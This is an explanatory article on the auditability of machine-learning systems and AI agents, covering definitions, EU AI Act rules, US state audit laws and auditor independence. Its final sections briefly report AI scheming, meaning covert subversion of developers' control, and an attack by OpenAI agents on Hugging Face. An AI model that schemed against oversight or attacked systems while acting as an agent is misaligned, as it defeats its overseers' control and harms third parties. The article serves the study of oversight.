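# Auditability of machine-learning systems and AI agents: definitions, audit procedures and the records agents leave

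## What an audit is and what makes a system auditable

An audit of a machine-learning system uses evidence to compare the system, or the organisation behind it, systematically with a stated standard. A system is auditable if it and the people who run it produce, keep and make available enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach a verdict. How well a system performs does not determine whether it can be audited. Auditability matters mainly because it supports accountability, which requires that an auditor can determine compliance and that somebody has to answer for violations.

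### How developers train a model and put it to use

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by weighted connections. The weights are numbers, known as parameters, and there are far too many to set by hand. Neural networks often have more than 100 million, according to *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by German security officials, inspection bodies and researchers. Today's large language models have many times that number.

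Training sets the parameters automatically. The developer supplies example data, an error function that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and a learning rule that adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. The developer also chooses some settings in advance, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each step, then monitors the intermediate results and starts again if they are poor. There is no standard procedure for this work. Developers rely on intuition and experience, according to Berghoff and colleagues, and often save money by starting from models and data made by others. The reasons for a choice are therefore lost unless someone writes them down.

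A language model is a neural network that developers first train on a very large amount of text to continue a passage plausibly, and then train further to be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of such general-purpose systems into stages, from collecting and cleaning data to monitoring and updating the system after release. The stages overlap, and different developers sometimes carry them out, so several firms may hold the evidence about one system. The provider develops a system and places it on the market. The deployer puts it to use by embedding the trained model in other software, feeding it inputs and acting on its outputs.

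An auditor cannot read a trained neural network the way one reads an ordinary program. A person can follow the rule in a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer), but a network's rule is spread across millions of numbers, and Berghoff and colleagues judged it mostly impossible for a human to interpret. Developers test networks by feeding them chosen inputs and observing the outputs, which covers only a small fraction of the inputs a network might receive. When Berghoff and colleagues wrote, mathematical proof of correct behaviour worked only for restricted cases. Much of the literature on auditability starts from this difficulty, though a good part of it concludes that it matters less than one would think.

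### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a database query, a web request or an email account. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task and a list of available tools. When the model replies with a request to use a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back for the next step. The loop continues until a reply contains no tool request or the harness stops the run. The harness usually also writes the record of the run, which includes its messages, tool calls, results and approvals.

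*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. Someone then has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nobody can answer these questions by examining the model alone, because the fault might lie in the customer database, the outside service, an instruction from the employee or an approval that a colleague gave too quickly.

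### The parts of an audit

Every audit has a criterion, evidence, a comparison and a verdict. The criterion is the rule, threshold or claim the auditor judges the system against. A test score alone is not an audit, because 91% accuracy is neither a pass nor a failure until someone has stated what accuracy the system needs.

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that illustrates the parts of an audit. Several small health-app companies store their users' data on a shared cloud platform, where researchers can run studies on it. Users have consented to some uses of their data and not to others. One audit question is whether the platform ran its consent check when it gathered the data for a study. The criterion is that the platform must run this check. The evidence is the stored results of consent checks and traces from other components in other formats, which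 the auditor has to link together. To make the comparison, the auditor goes through the study's data and looks for a matching check.

An audit can find that the platform complied, that it did not, or that nobody can tell because the platform overwrote the results or never stored them. Nian and colleagues call this third verdict "undecidable" and keep it separate from a finding of violation. A platform that receives it may have respected every user's wishes, but it was not auditable on that point.

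### Competing definitions of auditability

Waltersdorfer and colleagues searched the literature for an accepted definition of auditability with concrete technical content and found none. The existing definitions overlap a good deal, but they differ on what auditability is a property of and how much beyond the model it covers, so which systems count as auditable depends on the definition.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability in terms of a system's inherent characteristics, design features, and underlying technical and organisational processes, to the extent that these enable an audit. They draw on Li and Goel (2024), in *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI*, a systematic review that sorts auditability measures by the process under audit and the party responsible for it. Verma and colleagues also quote Li and Goel's own definition, which focuses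 on outsiders. Under that definition, auditability lets interested third parties "probe, understand, and review the algorithm's behavior" because somebody has disclosed the necessary information. Waltersdorfer and colleagues go further and define auditability as the auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts that answer concrete audit questions.

Suppose a company keeps thorough logs on a server that it refuses to open. If auditability is an inherent characteristic, the system has most of what it needs, although Verma and colleagues list accessibility among the requirements. The system is not auditable at all if auditability means what an auditor can obtain. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions a similar case in Australia, where an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies because the system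 belonged to a third party and counted as protected intellectual property. Whether good records existed made no difference to that applicant. The auditor-centred definition seems better here, but Waltersdorfer and colleagues count as auditors only people authorised to examine the system, which leaves out the journalists and researchers whom Li and Goel's "interested third parties" would include.

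Tying auditability to "concrete audit questions" also means that no system is auditable in general, only for particular questions. The health platform might hold all the information an auditor needs to check consent but none that would show whether its analyses work equally well for old and young patients. Anyone who calls a system auditable should be able to specify which questions they mean.

Cobbe and colleagues prefer the word "reviewability" and extend the audit beyond the model to the whole decision-making process. They took the idea from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public authorities. These courts generally examine whether the process behind a decision was proper, rather than whether the decision was right. For example, they check whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and whether the official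 made the decision personally instead of handing it to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to automated decisions in four stages, from commissioning through model building and decision-making to investigation. Their records cover the reasons for wanting a model and the terms of its purchase, as well as the consequences of the decisions. An auditor can use such records to examine why a housing office bought a scoring system, which access to the model alone would not explain.

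They want organisations to record selectively. Information has to be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who are owed an account. An organisation can hide its conduct as effectively by releasing a flood of documents as by releasing nothing. Gaps in the records can also be innocent. In what they call unwitting opacity, the people responsible for a system do not think to write down organisational decisions, perhaps because they are unaware that these matter for accountability. Verma and colleagues adopt reviewability as one half of their notion of auditability.

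*Audits for Trust* (Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) presents a framework for assessing how auditable a system is. The framework has three layers, and a gap in any of them limits the audit. The first requires verifiable claims about whether the system's methods are sound, whether it is useful for its purpose and whether it respects ethical and legal norms. The second requires evidence about the data, the model and the whole system, in the form of documentation, raw sources such as code, or logs. The third requires a means of validation, such as a technical interface through which auditors can run their own tests.

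They tested the framework on Moodle, a widely used learning platform whose version 4.3 includes a system that predicts which students are likely to drop out of a course. Incomplete documentation, weak monitoring functions and a lack of test data limited the system's auditability. Moodle ships with an untrained model, which each university or school then trains on its own platform, so even perfect documentation from the provider could leave an auditor without evidence about the predictions at a particular institution. This single case study shows that the framework can find gaps in auditability, but not whether closing them leads to better audits.

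Nian and colleagues apply auditability to something narrower still, a single run of an agent, and separate three levels that other authors tend to blend. Accountability is the goal, auditability is the system property that makes it attainable, and auditing is the activity of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Their central thesis, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is nearly true by definition given how they define the terms. The five conditions they place on the record of a run are more substantive. They also state that a run is auditable only relative to a set of policies, a particular record and a list of minimum scores, which the run either reaches or does not. The minimum scores depend on the deployment, and Nian and colleagues concede that they have no empirical guidance on where to set them, so a deployer who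 picks lenient ones can call almost any run auditable.

The definitions differ but are compatible. Reviewability suits questions about an institution's conduct over years, while the run-level definition suits a case like the misdirected email. All of them require evidence that someone other than its producer can use, which distinguishes auditability from several related concepts that people confuse with it.

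### Transparency, explainability, observability and monitoring

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for an audit, as two imagined cases show, although many writers have treated it as the key to accountability.

An opaque system can be audited on many questions, though not all. A benefits office, for example, might use a large neural network to rank applications. Nobody can say how the network weighs its inputs, but the office has stored the factors that the designers selected, the origin of the training data, the exact inputs and output for each application, the version of the model in force that day, and the name of the official who signed the decision. From these records, an auditor can establish whether the office fed the model outdated income figures, whether it used information that the law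 excludes, and whether officials ever departed from the ranking. Cobbe and colleagues make the same point about the legal duty to consider only relevant information, which reviewers can check from the choice of factors, the training data and the inputs without understanding how the model works. But if the network uses a combination of harmless-looking inputs as a stand-in for ethnicity, the list of inputs will not reveal it, and the auditor would have to compare outcomes across groups or run tests.

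An office might use a decision tree of ten questions, printed on one sheet of paper, that anyone can understand, but keep no logs. If an applicant complains about a refusal from last March, the auditor can work out what the tree would do with any given set of answers. The auditor cannot establish which answers the clerk entered, whether this version of the tree was in use, or whether the clerk overrode the result. The auditor can easily use the sheet to check a criterion about the rule itself, such as "the tree must not use nationality", but cannot determine whether the office met a criterion about its conduct. This matters because most complaints concern something that happened on a particular day, and the sheet only describes how the tree works in general.

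Transparency means that information about a system is available. Suppose a developer publishes a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose, performance and limits. The card reports 94% accuracy, with no meaningful difference between men and women, but the developer releases neither the test data nor the model and gives outsiders no way to run tests. The card provides some transparency, but in the terms of Fernsel and colleagues it supplies a claim without the evidence or the means of validation. An auditor could report only that the developer made the claim. A system can also be auditable without being transparent to the public, for example if a company shows its records to an inspector under a duty of confidentiality and publishes nothing. Verma and colleagues hold that auditability does not depend on a system being inherently transparent or explainable, though they grant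 that transparency and explainability make audits more effective.

In software engineering, observability is how well operators can follow what a running system is doing from the signals it emits. It is closer to auditability than explainability is, because it also depends on logs, but Nian and colleagues argue that good observability tools are not enough for an audit. Such tools tell an operator that something happened, they argue, whereas an auditor needs a record good enough to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. They find that existing tools do nothing to trace responsibility or protect the record against alteration. A dashboard for the email agent might display every prompt and the name of every tool, but omit who approved the message, what category of data it contained and whether anyone could have edited the entries since. An engineer could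 use that dashboard to find out why the agent was slow, but an auditor could not use it to decide whether the disclosure broke the company's policy.

Monitoring is an operator's continuous watch over a live system to catch faults or breaches as they occur. Fernsel and colleagues count monitoring tools among the means of validation, but a company can monitor a system without making it auditable. Suppose a filter checks each outgoing email and stops those that contain account numbers. If it keeps no record of which messages it stopped and which it let through, it may have prevented harm every day for a year, but an auditor would have nothing to examine. Improving the model does not make the system auditable either. Nian and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model, one whose behaviour matches what its designers and users intend, remains unauditable inside a poorly instrumented system.

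### Power's objection

These definitions all assume that auditability is worth having. The best-known reasons for doubt come from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, who was writing before the current interest in AI. *The Audit Society* traces the spread of auditing from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, and attributes it to political demands for accountability and control. Power doubts that audits can fully meet those demands. An auditor with limited time cannot inspect all the work of a hospital or university, so the auditor inspects its internal controls, and the organisation formalises its performance to provide something to inspect. Power had earlier described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase that Verma and colleagues quote. The side effects on the organisation are often harmful,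 because effort goes into the version of the work that can be checked.

Something similar could happen in machine learning. A developer facing a fairness audit could introduce a template for bias assessments, a committee to sign them and a register to store them. The auditor could then sample the register, find the signatures in order and report compliance, even though the model had not changed.

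Power later tried to explain why such practices persist when so many people, including auditors, have criticised them. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* attributes their persistence to the audit trail. In Power's model, keeping a trail produces accounts that an auditor can check and also shapes the dispositions of the people who keep it, so the habit sustains itself. Power (2024) presents this model in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* as an answer to earlier criticisms. The argument applies more to auditability than to audits themselves, because the advice in this literature is that organisations should arrange their work, from the design stage onwards, so that it leaves a trail.

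Defenders of audits can fairly reply that some audits demonstrably changed the product. *Outsider Oversight*, a study of third-party audits of algorithms, cites cases in which they led to radical redesigns of algorithms already in use. A register of signatures is unlikely to satisfy an outsider who tests what a system does to people. These cases prove that audits can work but not how often they do, since an audit that changed nothing is less likely to become well known. The study also criticises many policy proposals for favouring internal audits, which the company under scrutiny commissions, pays for and controls. Power's description fits those audits best. His objection is therefore strongest against audits of procedure that the auditee controls, and weaker against tests of behaviour by people the auditee did not choose.

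A defender can add that without a trail, people often have no knowledge of what happened. Without a record of the email agent's run, nobody can show that the agent broke the policy or that last year's favourable audit of it was an empty exercise. Evidence is therefore necessary for improvement, but there is little research on whether it is sufficient. In *Operationalizing AI Auditability Measures*, Li and Goel (2024) describe the measures of audit success in earlier studies as conjectures without concrete evidence of efficacy. They set out to supply that evidence with a survey of practitioners and an experiment on how auditability measures affect the feasibility, effectiveness and efficiency of an audit. Power's complaint, however, is about the organisation after the audit, and answering it would require measuring whether the audited systems treat people any better.

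## Who audits, who is audited and who must answer

How far Power's objection applies to an audit depends on who carries it out, who chose and pays the auditor, and what the law lets each side withhold.

### What the parties owe one another

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers. The software company, as the provider, controlled the design and training, so it must supply the evidence about them, including technical documentation, and a system that can keep logs. The supermarket, as the deployer, knows which applicants it turned away and whether a manager ever overruled the ranking, and the provider may know neither. An auditor who examines only one of the companies can miss a fault that involves both, for instance if the supermarket hires cashiers with a ranking that the provider built for office managers. If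 the program is an agent that delegates work to other firms' agents, more parties are involved, and dividing responsibility among them requires separate methods.

A deployer can also become a provider. Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by level of risk, this happens when a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. "High-risk" covers systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists what the original provider must then give the new one: documentation good enough to assess compliance, warnings about known failures, and technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Firms that supply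 models or components for a high-risk system must still agree in writing what information and access they will give.

Standard-setters write the criteria, and regulators enforce them and can compel answers. The rejected applicants have the most at stake and usually the least power, since they may not know that a program ranked them. In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of 152 people in or close to algorithmic auditing. Among other things, it recommends that organisations notify people when an algorithm takes part in a decision about them, and that auditors involve the people a system is most likely to harm.

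### What each auditor can see and what could bias it

An internal auditor works for the company being audited and may be able to see everything, including source code, training data and abandoned designs, while the company can still change the product. But the auditor's salary and promotion depend on the people whose work the auditor reviews. Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share internal audit results with outsiders, which is one reason outsiders do not regard those audits as independent.

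A contracted auditor comes from an outside firm and sees only what the contract allows. The auditor has a reputation to protect and income from other clients, but also wants the auditee to renew the contract. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call this a second-party audit and reserve "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the auditee. In American state laws, however, the "independent third party" is a firm that the developer hires.

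Independent outside auditors, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, usually see only what the public sees, but they can still find a great deal. The news organisation ProPublica used public records to examine COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported that it was biased against Black defendants. The company that made COMPAS disputed the finding. Outside auditors have biases of their own, because striking results bring them attention and funding, and finding no problems does not. They also tend to examine systems after deployment, and Verma and colleagues warn that harm can then spread before anyone fixes the fault.

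Regulators can compel companies to provide information that outsiders can only request. Under the amended AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to provide information or allow an inspection, and can fine those that refuse up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover per day. Regulators are more likely to lack staff than legal powers. Under the amending regulation, the Commission is to give the AI Office enough permanent employees with the right expertise.

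### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the European Union

Before selling a high-risk system in the European Union, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Most providers will do this themselves. For nearly all the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing, the provider examines its own system and signs a declaration. The exception is biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, which can require assessment by a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state for this work. However, a provider may still assess its own biometric system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that the European standards organisations write to match the Act.

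According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, notified bodies currently assess only the biometric systems within Annex III. The maker of the applicant-ranking program would therefore do its own assessment, and nobody outside the company would have to look at the program before it went on sale. Commentators often get this wrong. Verma and colleagues, for example, write that notified bodies evaluate hiring and education systems.

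AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the product's own assessment procedure, which may already involve a notified body. The amendments clarify that adding AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. Where product law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The people who write the standards therefore influence whether an outsider examines the product and what it must do to pass.

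When a notified body takes part, the provider generally chooses and pays it. The Act requires the body to be independent of the provider, and the state can withdraw the body's designation. Since July, states have designated bodies using a list of codes for the types of system each body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI".

None of these checks is compulsory yet. The Act originally applied most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. The amendments left the earlier start of the rules on notified bodies and general-purpose models unchanged, as the consolidated article in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms. These dates now hold:

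| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies and on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, for everything without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the sensitive uses of Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
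| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already on the market |

Many systems will go unassessed even after these dates, because the requirements apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly. If the software company sells its first copy of the ranking program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

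Regulators can act after a system goes on sale. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the documents that the Act requires if they need them for their work. Under the amendments, they request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which regulates products already on sale. If the authority does not hold the documents, it must get them from the provider or deployer. An equality commission could examine the ranking program this way, but probably only after applicants had complained.

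### State laws on frontier developers in the United States

The American state laws on third-party audits apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, not to the users of hiring software. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits as well (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

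The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

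The audit's criterion is weaker than its procedure, because the act does not say where a developer's danger thresholds should lie. The audit covers the section of the act that obliges a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets those thresholds and secures its models. A developer that faithfully followed a lax framework could therefore pass, which is close to the audit of procedure that Power criticised. The audit still has some value, because a developer that published a strict framework and then ignored it would fail, and the attorney general could seek a penalty.

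That penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the duty begins, and at most $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. Members of the public may also report serious incidents to the state, which must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

California has taken the opposite approach, regulating auditors but expressly not requiring any developer to undergo an audit. Its statute on "independent verification organizations", which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider their expertise, their conflicts of interest and whether they depend on the companies they assess. The organisations may accept payment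 from those companies at market rates, but not on terms tied to the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, adds that Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors. Illinois therefore requires audits but has no system for approving auditors, while California has such a system but does not require audits.

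### The independence problem

Illinois prohibits only the most obvious conflicts of interest between AI developers and their auditors. It bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides each year whether to rehire it, so the auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a lucrative consulting contract between the two firms would count. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of very large online platforms, is stricter about conflicts of interest. It excludes auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit, and limits how many years in a row one firm may serve.

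The developer also controls much of what others can learn from the audit. It may require the Illinois auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. It can remove whatever it judges necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes and justifies each removal. The Illinois General Assembly gave the attorney general and the state's emergency agency access only to the redacted report, even on request. A detailed account of a security weakness would help attackers, which justifies keeping it from the public but is a much weaker reason to withhold it from the official who has to decide whether the developer broke the law.

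An auditee can end an audit if the auditor has no legal right of access. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Facebook cited its users' privacy, but the researchers lost their access whether or not that was the real reason.

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and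 had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change produced the result. Measuring smoke against a numerical limit is also easier to repeat than judging a company's risk management. But the original Gujarat auditors worked under much the same arrangement that Illinois has now made compulsory, and it failed badly in Gujarat.

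### How well the remedies work

Accreditation deals mainly with competence. When the Illinois bill was in committee, Senator John Curran complained that nothing in it would stop a "next-door neighbor" from being the auditor, as WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports. Legislators then added the competence requirement, but no public body checks in advance that an auditor meets it. California's designation scheme would fill that gap. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also favour formal evaluation of auditors, though they are more tentative about accreditation. Because there are few agreed methods, an early scheme might simply certify whoever is already in business. A licence also doesn't remove an auditor's wish to please a client. Arthur Andersen was a leading licensed accounting firm when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, whose fraud destroyed both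 firms. The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's collapse as proof that auditors have their reputations at stake, but it also suggests that the risk to reputation can be too weak a deterrent.

After Enron, the United States created a board that inspects the work of companies' financial auditors and can discipline them. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and the environment for *Outsider Oversight*, and they argue for a similar body for AI. They conclude that audits are unlikely to produce accountability unless governments also design the institutions around them. An oversight board could repeat a sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that auditors would risk being caught if they passed a system that should have failed. An earlier version of California's SB 813, which the State Assembly analysed, would have set up a standing commission to write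 standards and develop procedures for suspending auditors. The final law instead gives a narrower task to an existing agency.

Legal protection helps people who already have information or can gather it. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities. In California, such employees can sue over retaliation themselves, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These protections do not cover outside academics who test a model, and the developer can close their accounts. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for them, in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A company would give up little by making this promise, but it would also decide who had acted in good faith, so a statute would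 protect researchers better.

Mandatory access is the most important of these remedies, because no auditor can judge evidence that the auditee withholds, but it is not enough by itself. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. A developer could likewise show auditors a more cautious version of its model than the one its customers use. Auditors therefore need a way to confirm that they are testing the real product, and the Illinois act does not specify one.

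The remedy with the best experimental support is to stop auditees from choosing and paying their own auditors, but none of the three states has adopted it. Illinois could do so fairly easily, because it already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. It could assign auditors itself and pay them from the same levy. The European Union comes closest. Its amendments make the Commission, rather than a body the provider picks, responsible for assessing systems before sale if they fall under the AI Office and need outside assessment.

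### The case for voluntary audits

Industry argues for voluntary arrangements partly on practical grounds. Standards are immature, and a legal duty could lock in poor methods or produce expensive audits that find little. The European Union's delay supports this argument. Qualified auditors are scarce, and every outsider who handles unreleased models is a security risk. Companies also want one set of rules instead of fifty state ones. An advocate named Kudon told WTTW News that late changes to the Illinois bill departed from the plan for three states to follow the same framework. California's legislators accepted part of industry's case, and a California State Senate press release describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework".

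Some supporters of audits also expect much of the pressure for them to come from the market. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of frontier developers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Brundage thinks insurers could require audits before issuing policies, and that corporate customers and investors might demand them too. AVERI does not conduct audits itself, but its donors include an insurer that writes AI standards and would benefit if audits against those standards became common.

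Brundage draws on seven years at OpenAI to argue against leaving audits voluntary. Nobody forces companies to work with outside experts, Brundage told Kahn, and they "kind of write their own rules." A company that can choose whether to be audited can also limit the audit to a narrow question or stop it after a bad result. The shortage of auditors supports both sides of the debate. It is a reason to phase in an audit requirement, as Illinois has done, but people are unlikely to train as auditors if companies don't have to hire them, and Kahn notes that AI companies often hire away the few who are qualified.

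The critics have the stronger argument on independence, but industry has a fair point about timing. Market pressure will probably produce some audits, but they will cover what the people demanding them want to know. An insurer, for example, wants to know about losses it might have to pay for. If a rejected job applicant never learns that a program ranked her, she will not make a claim, and the insurer will have nothing to pay.

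## Choosing the question, the criteria and the access

An auditor with a contract or a legal power to inspect still has to decide what to look for. A rejected applicant cares whether the hiring model is fair, but nobody can audit the claim "the hiring model is fair" until it specifies which software it covers, whose applications count and what result would be unfair.

### Turning an aim into a question

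A supermarket chain might hire cashiers with a ranking program made by a software company. An auditor of that system has to set a system boundary, which defines the parts to be examined. The boundary could include only the ranking program, or also the supermarket's settings and the managers who can overrule the ranking. The auditor also has to choose a population, such as everyone who applied for a cashier's job between January and June. If the population leaves out people whom a filter rejected before the program ranked them, the auditor will miss the filter's effects.

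The criterion has to be measurable. One example is the "four-fifths rule", from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule compares groups' selection rates (the share of each group's applicants who are selected) and treats a rate below four-fifths of the highest as a sign of discrimination.

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women applied, and the program recommended 300 men and 200 women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83, so the program passes a threshold of 0.8. Managers then change the list and interview 290 men and 176 women. The rates are now 29% and 22%, and the ratio is 0.76, so the hiring process as a whole fails. Both results are correct. The software company would presumably prefer an audit of the program alone, but the whole process determines which applicants get interviews.

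Whether the program passes also depends on how the threshold is applied. If these applicants are a sample of the people the program will rank in future, the 95% confidence interval for its ratio runs from about 0.72 to 0.97. The program passes if only the observed ratio has to meet the 0.8 threshold, but not if the company has to show that the underlying ratio is very probably above 0.8. Someone should choose between these readings before anyone calculates the ratio, because afterwards each side will favour the one that suits it.

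A different criterion might require that equally capable men and women have the same chance of an interview. That is arguably closer to what most people mean by fairness, but the supermarket learns how good cashiers are only by hiring them, so it has no evidence of how capable the people it turned away were. The choice of criterion can also decide whether a system is judged fair. In the dispute over COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, each side's figures supported its position on the measure it used. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk more often than white defendants. The program's developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

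An auditable version of the original aim would be "Between January and June, were women who applied for cashier jobs interviewed at a rate at least 0.8 times that of men?" To answer this, the auditor needs every application, including those the filter rejected, a list of whom the managers interviewed, and each applicant's sex, which the supermarket may never have recorded. To find out whether the program or the managers caused a gap, the auditor also needs the program's version, scores and cut-off on each day. If some of this is missing, the auditor can narrow the question and say so, or report that it cannot be decided.

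This is harder for claims about the most capable models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has tried it for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the subject to attempts by a model to subvert its developers' means of aligning and controlling it or its successors. Developers must then be able to claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while in use inside the company, and that they would detect subversive reasoning. An auditor would have to examine the training process to check the first claim and the logs of internal use to check the third. Checking the second would also require a definition of a "strong" test.

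Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature given the state of the science. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to any audit that promises to certify a model as safe. It is a weaker objection to an audit of whether a company followed its own release procedure, because that audit already has a criterion.

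### Model, application or organisation

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three layers of audit. A governance audit examines how a provider designs and releases its models. A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model. The paper recommends combining them, so that the results of each audit inform the others.

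If the ranking program runs on a general language model, a model audit could measure whether that model associates certain jobs with men, but its auditors would not know that a supermarket planned to use it to hire cashiers. An application audit could measure the interview rates but not explain why they differ. A governance audit might find that the software company never tests for bias, which would matter to all its customers. But a company with excellent procedures can still sell a biased program.

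*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of the companies that build the most powerful models should examine the whole organisation. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor treats one part as if it represented the whole. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public product and overlook an internal version with broader permissions. The developer might loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the same model behaves differently. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may contribute to harm when other software chains many of its actions. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored model weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

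They therefore want auditors to look at a company's governance and computing hardware as well as its models and systems. Records of hardware use can reveal a large training run that the company never disclosed.

Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself moving into the longer-term work inside companies that it recommends, but its argument about timing holds regardless, because a test at release cannot prevent harm that a model does before then.

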